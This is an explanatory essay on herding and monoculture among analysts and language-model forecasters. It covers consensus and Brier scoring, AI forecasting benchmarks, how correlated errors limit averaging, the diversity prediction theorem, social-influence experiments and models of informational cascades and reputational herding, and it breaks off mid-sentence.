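# Herding and Monoculture Among Language-Model Forecasters and the Analysts Who Use Them

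## Forecasters, consensus and four reasons why forecasts agree

Herding and monoculture can both produce agreement among forecasters that is not evidence that they are right. Forecasters who herd move their forecasts towards what others say. In a monoculture, forecasters rely on the same tool, or on tools that make similar mistakes, and may never look at one another's work. Economists have studied herding among stock analysts for decades. Monoculture became a practical concern in forecasting more recently, when large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) began to forecast about as well as the best people and analysts began to consult them. Pooling forecasts usually improves accuracy, but only to the extent that the forecasters' mistakes differ and cancel out.

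### Who forecasts, and what a consensus is

The most closely watched forecasters are sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and investment banks and predict what companies will earn, usually as earnings per share. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (Christ, Kim and Yip, 2025), analysts build financial models from company and industry reports and from data they collect themselves from customers, suppliers and competitors. Collecting their own data gives analysts private information, meaning something that one forecaster knows and the others do not.

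Economists forecast too, often in surveys. The European Central Bank polls professional forecasters every quarter, and in the first quarter of 2026 they expected inflation to fall from 2.1% in 2025 to 1.8% in 2026 and then rise to 2.0% in 2027 (ECB, 2026). On question platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can put a probability on an event or a range on a number. Typical questions in its spring 2026 tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people bet on similar questions, and readers treat the price as a probability. Language models now answer the same questions, both in their own tournaments and alongside people.

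A consensus forecast is the mean or median of a group's forecasts of the same quantity or event. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions and gives recent forecasts more weight in the figure on its public pages. Investors judge a company's results against the analysts' consensus, so a firm can report a record profit and still disappoint them. Central banks watch the consensus on inflation for signs that people no longer believe the target will be met. Relying on consensus forecasts has some basis. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions on four platforms, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

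Dispersion is how far apart the forecasts in a group lie. Readers tend to take low dispersion for confidence, and sometimes it is.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a retailer will beat the consensus and a 30% chance that it will cut its dividend. The retailer beats the consensus and does not cut its dividend. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is their mean, 0.065. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a 95% forecast for something that does not happen has a squared error of 0.90.

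Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster has to score lower. Differences that look small on this scale can be large. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, pointed out in 2024 that a person would score 0.081 by saying 72% for every event that goes on to happen and 28% for every event that does not. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with people, converts its scores to a percentage. Epoch AI explains that 100 is perfect on this scale and 50 is an uninformed guess.

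### How a language model arrives at a probability

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a language model's internal numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, the developer then trains the model on example answers and graded attempts so that it follows instructions and reasons through problems. Neither stage covers last week's news, so a forecasting system adds retrieval, in which a program searches for recent articles and puts them, or a summary of them, into the prompt.

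Metaculus publishes the short prompt that its own bots use. It addresses the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview, then supplies the question, some background, the exact criteria for a yes, a summary of the news and today's date. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt also recommends giving the status quo extra weight. The model ends its answer with a percentage.

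Competitive systems run the model inside a larger program. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls this program a "scaffold" and describes it as leading an ordinary frontier model through a long research process. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives the common recipe as an off-the-shelf model, retrieval, a structured prompt, and several answers pooled into one. Answers pooled in this way, whether from one model or several, are called an ensemble.

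Language-model forecasters share many of their inputs. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 in-house bots on different models with one prompt, and the best twelve all got their news from the same service, AskNews. When two of those bots agree, the cause may be the models, the prompt, the articles or the facts themselves.

### Ten analysts, one number

Suppose ten analysts forecast next year's earnings for one retailer, and all ten publish figures between $1.95 and $2.05 a share. The consensus is $2.00 and dispersion is low. The analysts could agree for at least four different reasons.

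The ten analysts may agree because they have the same good evidence. The retailer reports its sales every month, and its rents and wages hardly change. Each analyst works alone from the accounts and arrives at roughly $2.00, and the firm earns $2.01. Competent people who look at informative public facts ought to agree, so this is neither herding nor monoculture. Pushing the analysts to spread out would make their forecasts worse.

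Forecasts may agree because forecasters copy one another. Suppose three analysts forecast that a retailer will earn $2.00 a share. A fourth has visited the shops, seen a lot of unsold stock, and estimates $1.80. After seeing the other three forecasts, she decides she must have missed something and publishes $1.97. Later analysts see four figures near $2.00 and publish similar ones. The retailer earns $1.82. This is herding, which means moving a forecast towards what others say, against one's own information. The boundary of herding is unclear because other people's forecasts are also evidence, and an analyst who learns something real from them should move somewhat. But the fourth analyst moved nearly all the way, so what she saw in the shops barely affected the consensus.

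Pay or reputation may reward closeness to the group. Suppose the fourth analyst is now confident in her own estimate of $1.80 but publishes $1.97, because being wrong alongside nine colleagues would do her little harm and being wrong alone could lose her the job. This is also herding, but hiding the early figures would not stop it as it would stop the copying in the previous case. She would still try to guess what the group was going to forecast. Incentives can also push the other way. A newcomer who wants clients to notice him might estimate $1.80 and publish $1.50. Moving a forecast further from the consensus than one's own information warrants is called anti-herding, and it raises dispersion without adding knowledge.

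Forecasts may also agree because the analysts share a source that errs. Suppose no analyst visits the shops or sees another's forecast. Each gives the retailer's report to the same language model, which counts a one-off gain from the sale of a warehouse as ordinary profit, and each gets an answer close to $2.00. The retailer again earns $1.82. This is monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors, whether or not they copy each other. The analysts in this example have not herded, because none of them moved towards another's forecast. Ten analysts using ten different models would do no better if all ten models made the same mistake about the warehouse sale.

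The ten analysts are still a monoculture when the model's reading of the report is correct. The monoculture is harmless on that occasion, and from outside they look exactly like ten people with the same good evidence. Analysts can also make the same error without sharing a model. If the retailer had falsified its accounts, all ten would be wrong together, with no herding and no monoculture in the sense used here.

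Herding and monoculture differ in the analysts' unpublished estimates. When analysts herd, their spreadsheets still contain $1.80 and other figures that differ from the consensus, and someone who could collect them might build a better average. In a monoculture, all ten spreadsheets contain $2.00, so collecting them would not improve the average.

In practice, these reasons overlap. An analyst might take a $2.00 forecast from a model, then adjust it towards the published consensus of colleagues who used the same model. The model may also have retrieved a news article that quotes that consensus.

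### How good the AI forecasters are

Analysts would have little reason to rely on a model that forecast badly, as most did a year or two ago. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd within a year.

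AI systems have since closed, or very nearly closed, the gap with expert forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction platforms.

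Metaculus runs a separate contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the professionals won. In the four seasons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20.0. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, a loss far too small to distinguish from chance, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, scoring −12.08.

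AI agents have also done well in open competition. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but has changed his mind. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. This gap matters for analysts because many of them have a general chatbot rather than a specialised system.

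Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in the ForecastBench comparison date from July 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that make them good. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasts, but the institute behind ForecastBench concedes that the data are old and planned a new round for autumn 2026. An objection more relevant to herding is that models may copy the market, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the benchmark had shown it.

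Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, followed this up on 423,396 resolved forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price given in the question, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple tests. ForecastBench's baseline models score 51.5 on the percentage scale without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would score 70.9. Superforecasters also had the price, and only they and Cassi's system come close to a convincing lead over it. Dominus notes that a forecast can resemble a price without anyone having copied it. Even so, I would read parity on these questions as parity between forecasters who both started from a crowd's opinion, which means less than parity between independent ones.

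### How many analysts use AI

Surveys of AI use in finance give very different results, mostly because their respondents and questions differ. The most relevant survey, published by Christ and colleagues in September 2025, covered 190 sell-side analysts at 140 firms. Of the analysts, 58% used AI at least "a little", and the average rating was 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). Fewer than 3% said they used it mainly to produce independent forecasts. In interviews, analysts described using it to learn about unfamiliar industries and to pull figures from filings and call transcripts.

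The investors who read analysts' work report heavier use. Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* covered a survey by the advisory firm Brunswick without giving its sample size. In that survey, 54% of institutional investors called AI outputs an important part of their research, and 46% said they had become more likely to skip earnings calls and read AI summaries instead. In February 2026, CFOtech UK's *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows* reported on an online survey of 529 finance professionals, in which 93% were using or evaluating AI but only 25% said their firm or team had fully integrated it. Hebbia, which ran that survey, sells AI tools to the finance industry, and the 93% includes people who were only evaluating AI.

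Fund managers fall somewhere in between. AllMind's *AI in Asset Management* (2026), a vendor's summary of other people's surveys, cites one by the consultancy Mercer in which 55% of 131 managers had integrated AI into their investment process and another 27% were piloting it. Morningstar's *AI in Active Fund Management* (2026) reviews notes that the fund research company's own 130 analysts wrote between 2019 and 2026, covering about 3,200 investment strategies a year. It concludes that AI has sped up research but still plays a limited part in investment decisions, mostly at a small group of technologically advanced managers.

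When these surveys were taken, few analysts were asking a model for the earnings figure, but many more were letting one read for them, and that is enough to produce the warehouse mistake. If ten analysts skip the retailer's earnings call and read summaries from the same model, they can each build a forecast by hand and still base it on the same misreading.

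## How shared errors limit what averaging can do

When ten analysts rely on the same misread summary, the mistake goes into all ten forecasts and stays in their average. In most groups, forecasters share only part of their error, and averaging reduces only the part they don't share.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose N analysts forecast a retailer's earnings, and none of them is systematically high or low. Their errors all have the same variance, s², so s is the typical size of a miss. The correlation between any two analysts' errors is r. When r is 0, their errors have no tendency to rise and fall together, and when r is 1, they always miss by the same amount in the same direction.

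The error of the average forecast is the sum of the N errors divided by N. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of each forecaster with every other. Here there are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing by N² gives:

variance of the average's error = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/N

Adding forecasters does not shrink the term r·s², because it does not contain N. One can think of each analyst's error as a shared error, such as the misread warehouse sale, with variance r·s², plus a private error with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging partly cancels the private errors but leaves the shared error unchanged, because it is the same in every forecast.

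If ten analysts each typically miss by 10 cents a share and their errors are independent, their consensus typically misses by 3.2 cents. If their errors correlate at 0.2, it misses by 5.3 cents, and at 0.7, by 8.5 cents. Adding another 990 analysts whose errors also correlate at 0.7 would reduce the miss only to 8.4 cents.

### The effective number of forecasters

The effective number of forecasters is how many independent forecasters would give an average as accurate as the actual group's. The average of M independent forecasters has an error variance of s²/M. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for M gives:

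effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Error correlation r | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Averaging ten equally accurate forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.2 reduces error about as much as averaging 3.6 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.7, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and even a hundred would be less accurate than two independent ones.

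*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when the sources' errors are related. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for panels of language models that judge answers. It also covers negative correlation, where forecasters tend to miss in opposite directions and their average is more accurate than that of an independent group. Large groups cannot have much negative correlation. Ten forecasters, for example, cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/9.

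Published effective numbers are worth recalculating. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports about 1.3 for three models whose errors correlate at 0.77, but the formula gives about 1.2.

Because of the shared term, the most accurate colleague is not always the best one to average with. If an analyst typically misses by 10 cents, averaging with an equally accurate colleague whose errors correlate with hers at 0.7 reduces the typical miss to 9.2 cents. Averaging instead with a colleague who typically misses by 12 cents, but whose errors correlate with hers at only 0.2, reduces it to 8.5 cents.

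When every pair of forecasters correlates equally, a better method of combining them does not remove the floor on their error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for models that answer yes or no, under a standard statistical model of correlated noise. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time and the noise behind their answers correlates at 0.7. By the paper's formula, the best rule for combining an unlimited number of them would be wrong about 16% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, it would be wrong about 3% of the time.

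*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the COVID-19 ensemble of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention improved on a simple baseline by about 34%. The paper calculates that 28 unbiased models, each only 5% better than the baseline, would have improved on it by 97% if their errors were uncorrelated. That figure is too high because it comes from dividing the typical error by 28. Averaging divides the variance by 28 but the typical error only by the square root of 28, about 5.3, so the ideal improvement is nearer 82%. The paper attributes the gap between the ideal and actual improvement mainly to correlated errors. One cluster in its analysis contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. If that is the correlation of their errors, averaging all 14 reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.15 independent models would.

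The formula leaves out bias, which adds to the error. If all the analysts tend to be 5 cents too optimistic, the consensus will tend to be too, and adding more analysts with the same bias will not reduce that error.

### Why more disagreement need not mean more accuracy

The variance formula describes errors over many questions. On any single question, the group's error also has an exact relationship to how far apart its forecasts lie. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks:

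group error = average individual error − spread

Group error is the squared miss of the average forecast, individual error is the squared miss of one forecaster, and spread is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average. Group error equals the average individual error minus the spread. This follows because each forecaster's miss is the sum of two differences, one between the forecast and the group average and one between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which vanishes on averaging because the forecasts' differences from their average add up to zero.

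Two forecasters give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average of the two forecasts is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. Each forecast lies 0.1 from that average, so the spread is 0.1² = 0.01. The group error equals the average individual error minus the spread, or 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Aitchison and colleagues note that later work extended this result to other scores, including the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses.

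Since spread is never negative, the group's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members. Krogh and Vedelsby made use of the fact that spread can be calculated before anyone knows the outcome. Group error cannot be negative either, so the average individual error must be at least as large as the spread. A wide spread therefore means that the forecasters are inaccurate on average, but a narrow spread does not show that they are accurate, because they may all be close to the same wrong answer.

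The social scientist Scott Page made this identity famous as the "diversity prediction theorem" in his 2007 book *The Difference*. Read quickly, it seems to promise that a group will become more accurate if its members disagree more, since spread carries a minus sign. But changing the forecasts to increase the spread also changes the average individual error. Here are four pairs of forecasts for the same event, which happens:

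| Forecasts | Average individual error | Spread | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Moving two forecasts from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 1.0 multiplies their spread by nine and leaves the group exactly as accurate. Moving them to 0.2 and 0.8 instead increases the spread just as much but nearly triples the group error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the general objection that it is a mathematical mistake to think large diversity is enough to make the group's error small.

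Krogh and Vedelsby correctly stated that more disagreement helps if individual errors do not rise, but their own experiment shows how hard this is to arrange. They trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple curve and withheld a different 40 examples from each to make the networks disagree more. Each network then had less to learn from, and the ensemble was no more accurate than one whose networks were each trained on all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

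Data from professional forecasters also contradict the quick reading that greater spread means a more accurate consensus. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined forecasts of US nominal GDP from 1968 to 2019 in the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's Survey of Professional Forecasters, with about 37 economists in a typical survey. Greater spread went with larger consensus errors, with rank correlations of 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. This is consistent with the identity, because when a quarter is harder to forecast, the economists disagree more and each of them also misses by more. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, found no significant relationship between spread and accuracy when people guessed how many candies a jar held, how long a strip of paper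 was and how many pages a book had. They describe this as disagreeing with the theorem, but no data can contradict an algebraic identity. Their result counts against the claim that spread predicts accuracy.

Reia and Fontanari go further and argue that the wisdom of crowds is largely an illusion produced by remembering the successes. Across 8,650 sets of forecasts, the consensus beat every individual in 1.7% of cases and most individuals in 66.8%. This is a useful corrective, but it doesn't justify picking one forecaster at random, because by the identity a random pick's expected squared error is never lower than the consensus's.

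They also found that 85% of the consensus forecasts missed by more than chance would plausibly explain if the forecasters were unbiased. But their test assumes that forecasters' errors are independent. Economists with no lasting bias would also fail it if they all missed the same recession, so the result is as much a sign of shared error as of bias.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a study of 15 language models, Douven (2026) cites Reia and Fontanari's result and distinguishes two meanings of "diversity". One is spread, the distance between forecasts on a single question. The other is weakly correlated errors, which can be observed only over many questions with known outcomes. Douven relies on weakly correlated errors and makes no claim based on the theorem.

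For unbiased forecasters, the two formulas give an expected spread of (1 − r)·s²·(N − 1)/N, which is the average individual error minus the expected group error. A lower r and a higher s both increase spread, but a lower r makes the consensus more accurate and a higher s makes it less accurate.

Consider two groups of ten analysts, each with a typical spread of 8.5 cents. In the first group, the analysts typically miss by 10 cents and their errors correlate at 0.2, so the consensus misses by 5.3 cents. In the second, they typically miss by 16.3 cents and their errors correlate at 0.7, so the consensus misses by 14 cents. An investor looking at one set of forecasts from each group could not tell the groups apart.

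### What happens when forecasters see one another's estimates

Spread can also shrink because forecasters learn what the others think. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on this. It involved 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. For two questions they saw none of the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds.

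The researchers paid students up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each estimate, depending on how close it was to the truth, and nothing for agreeing with the group. This removed one motive for herding, so any movement towards the group came from students who thought the others might know something.

Most students guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. The true number of murders was 198, but the arithmetic mean of the first guesses was 838. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extremely high guesses, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured spread and error on a logarithmic scale.

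When students saw others' answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this by counting the estimates on each side of the truth and taking the smaller number, so 6 means the truth was in the middle and 0 means everyone was on the same side of it. Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about one compared with seeing none. The students also became more confident.

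A footnote reports that the error of the group's average fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a coincidence in their questions. The geometric mean of the students' estimates started a little too low, and the arithmetic mean on their screens was far too high, so seeing it pulled their estimates up toward the correct answer.

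Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that individual students became more accurate. This follows from the identity, because if the group error stays the same and the spread shrinks, the average individual error falls by as much as the spread does. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed but argued that the danger is to an outsider who consults the group. Such a person sees several confident experts and assumes that the truth lies between their answers, when it may lie outside all of them.

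Both sides are right, but about different people. A student can improve an estimate by looking at the others' answers, but someone who already averages the group's estimates gains nothing when its members move towards that average. Suppose ten analysts, who typically miss by 10 cents and whose errors correlate at 0.2, all replace their forecasts with the group's average. The average still typically misses by 5.3 cents, and now so does every analyst. Their errors correlate perfectly, so their effective number has dropped from 3.6 to 1. An effective number measures how much averaging improves on a single member, so it can fall because the members have improved. Herding does harm if a reader treats the ten identical forecasts as ten separate opinions, or if the analysts settle on a figure other than the average.

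Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, worked out how error changes when forecasters converge on a value other than their original average. The change in average individual squared error equals the change in the group's squared error plus the change in spread. If two forecasters who said 0.6 and 0.8 both move to 0.69 and the event happens, the group error rises from 0.09 to 0.096, but the average individual error falls from 0.10 to 0.096.

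Pilgrim and Becker then reanalysed six earlier experiments, including the one in Zurich, with 2,236 trials in all. Estimates moved closer together in 90% of trials. When people could see one another's estimates on equal terms, or could talk, those who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose average became less accurate. This was not reliably true when a few people had far more influence than the rest. Even the people who were usually most accurate tended to gain from exchange.

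In Pilgrim and Becker's model, the average gets worse when people with ordinary opinions have more influence than people with accurate ones. They could not test this part of the model because the experiments did not record each person's influence.

The effect of social influence also depends on the group's initial estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the Zurich results with a simple mathematical model and concluded that it makes little sense to ask whether influence is good or bad in general, because the answer depends on how spread out and how accurate the group was to begin with. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reported similar findings from four experiments with 2,885 people. The effect of concentrating influence in a few people depended on how the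 initial estimates were distributed, so the same network can help one crowd and mislead another.

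## Why a forecaster may follow or flee the consensus

The students in Zurich earned nothing for agreeing with one another, but their estimates still converged. Professional forecasters have the same reason to look at each other's figures, and they have others because employers, clients and newspapers judge them on what they publish. Since about 1990 economists have modelled these motives one at a time. In some models forecasters copy one another, and in others they exaggerate their differences.

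### Copying because others may know something

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose, one after another, between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person's hint favours B, which cancels out the hint she infers from the first person's choice, so she relies on the initial 51% and chooses A. The third person knows that the second would have chosen A whatever her hint, so he learns nothing from her choice and chooses A for the same reason she did. So does everyone after him, and all 100 eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

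None of the diners is foolish or wants to conform, and each bears the full consequences of her own choice. The harm falls on people further back in the queue. If the second diner had followed her own hint, the third would have learned something from her, and most of the queue would have ended up at B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave the mechanism its usual name, the informational cascade, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person does best to copy the people before her, whatever her own information. Suppose analysts predict in turn whether a retailer will beat the consensus, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Each analyst has a private signal that is right two times in three. She hears the earlier answers but not the signals behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows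 her own signal.

The first analyst answers according to her signal. So does the second, because if her signal contradicts the first answer, the evidence is balanced and she goes with her own. The first two answers therefore reveal both analysts' signals. If both are yes, the third analyst says yes even if her own signal is no, because two signals outweigh one. Her answer reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth analyst also has only the first two signals and his own to go on. He says yes too, as does everyone after him. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out and the third analyst is in the same position as the first.

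The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. They differ with probability 4/9, in which case the process starts again. A right cascade is four times as likely as a wrong one, so one cascade in five is wrong. Disagreement only delays a cascade, and the chance that none has begun after ten analysts is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%.

The queue has a one-in-five chance of settling on the wrong answer whether it contains fifty analysts or a million. If the analysts answered separately, a majority vote of five would be wrong 21% of the time, a vote of seven 17% of the time, and a vote of 101 less than once in a thousand. The cascade is therefore about as reliable as five separate opinions. Someone who understood the queue would put 80% on its answer, but a reader who mistook a thousand yeses for separate opinions would be almost certain of it.

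The rule for ties affects the result. Banerjee has people follow their own signals when they are indifferent, a rule chosen to minimize herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin, which makes the second analyst's answer weaker evidence of her signal. Their formula gives a wrong cascade two times in seven when signals are right two times in three.

A little public news can break a cascade because the cascade rests on so few signals. In the example, a public report that contradicts the cascade is enough to make the next analyst use her own information again, even if the report is no more reliable than one analyst's signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the effect for signals that are right 75% of the time. Without public news, the cascade is correct 81% of the time when it reaches the 1,000th person. An average of one public release per 1,000 people raises this to 86%,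 and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

The order of speaking matters too. If the best-informed person goes first, the second defers to her and the group learns only her signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest it may be better for the least informed to go first. Banerjee shows that a large group can do better if the first few people choose without seeing anyone else's choice.

Cascades depend on choices being too coarse to reveal what people know. Later analysts can't tell from a yes how doubtful the person was. Banerjee contrasts this with a case where people take turns guessing a number and lose more the further their guess is from the truth. Others can then infer the signal behind each guess, and the guesses converge on the right answer.

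The fourth analyst in the retailer example estimated $1.80 after three colleagues had published $2.00. If each colleague did separate work as good as hers, her best forecast is the average of the four figures, $1.95. A reader who knows that she averages can work back from $1.95 to her $1.80, so the group loses no information. A strict cascade is therefore much less likely with forecasts in dollars and cents than with buy-or-sell recommendations. A numerical forecast can still mislead if people misjudge where earlier figures came from. If two of the three colleagues copied the third, the fourth analyst has only two independent estimates to average, and her best forecast is $1.90.

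Herding also requires that private signals have limited strength. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, point out that if people sometimes receive conclusive evidence, no run of earlier choices can outweigh it. For example, an analyst who has seen the retailer's actual accounts will not follow earlier forecasts that contradict them.

### Copying because agreement looks like ability

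While people in a cascade want to be right, *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) studies managers who want to look competent. It finds that under certain circumstances these managers copy one another's investments and ignore substantial private information, which is rational for them but bad for society.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, manager A decides whether to invest, and manager B sees that decision before making her own. Each manager is either able or weak, and neither knows which she is. Each receives a signal about the investment, which is informative if she is able and noise if she is weak. Employers judge each manager after seeing both decisions and how the investment turns out, and the managers care only about that judgment. They also assume that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they see the same true but imperfect evidence, whereas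 weak managers' errors are unrelated.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Half of all managers are able. Able managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and weak managers' signals are coin tosses. Good and bad investments are equally common. If employers assume that B acts on her own signal, this is how likely they think it is that she is able, starting from 50%:

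| B's decision | B turns out right | B turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with A | 65% | 46% |
| Disagrees with A | 53% | 13% |

B loses 4 percentage points if she is wrong alongside A and 37 if she is wrong alone. Two able managers never disagree in this example, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is weak. Two able managers could easily make the same mistake through bad luck.

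Suppose A invests and B's signal is against it. The two signals cancel out, so B thinks the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. Her reputation will be 56% on average if she agrees with A and 33% if she disagrees, so she invests.

Employers may work out that B copies A whatever her signal. They then learn nothing from her decision, and her reputation stays at 50% whether the investment succeeds or fails. That is still better than the 33% she can expect from disagreeing, so this kind of herding persists even when the audience knows about it.

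Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding in their model required able managers' errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this is true only in a special case, where a manager's signal by itself reveals nothing about her ability. In the example, this case requires good and bad investments to be equally likely. Suppose instead that 60% of investments are good and that able managers' errors are independent. A manager who turns out to be right then has a reputation of 62%, and one who turns out to be wrong has 29%, whatever A did. If A invests and B gets a contrary signal, the two signals cancel, and B again thinks the investment has a 60% chance of success. Agreeing with A will give her an average reputation of 48%, against 42% for disagreeing, so she copies him. She does so because the evidence favors his choice, much as in a cascade.

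It matters more that the managers don't know their own ability. Suppose some managers have private reasons to think they are able. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, when half of all managers are able and able managers' signals are identical, B always copies A if even the promising managers have less than a two-thirds chance of being able. Above that level, promising managers act on their own signals, and some of the less promising ones contradict A just to seem promising, which is anti-herding.

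Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, applied similar reasoning to stock analysts, whose clients cannot observe ability directly. Analysts in this model tend to publish forecasts closer to what people already expected than their information warrants. They also publish forecasts similar to those other analysts have already released, even when their own information does not justify it. This result undermines the assumption that forecasts reflect analysts' private information without bias, which researchers often make when they use forecasts to measure what investors expect.

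Ottaviani and Sørensen give a simple case that helps explain the pull of prior expectations. Strong analysts know they are strong and report their signals. Weak analysts know their signals are worthless, so their most accurate forecast is the outcome everyone thinks likelier. But if every weak analyst made that forecast, an unlikely forecast would prove that its author was strong, and weak analysts would start making unlikely forecasts too. They therefore often forecast the likelier outcome and occasionally bluff by forecasting the other. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe similar motives, writing that managers may "hide in the herd" to avoid evaluation or "ride the herd" to prove their quality.

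### Shading towards what everyone expects

A forecaster may have reason to distort her forecast even with no colleagues to copy. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study a forecaster who wants her audience to think she is well informed. The audience sees her forecast and later the outcome, and knows that talented forecasters receive signals closer to the truth. The forecaster does not know how talented she is.

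Suppose that everyone expects the retailer to earn $2.00 a share, and that such expectations typically miss by 10 cents. An analyst's own research points to $1.80, and her research also typically misses by 10 cents. Her honest forecast is halfway between, $1.90. In general, the honest forecast is

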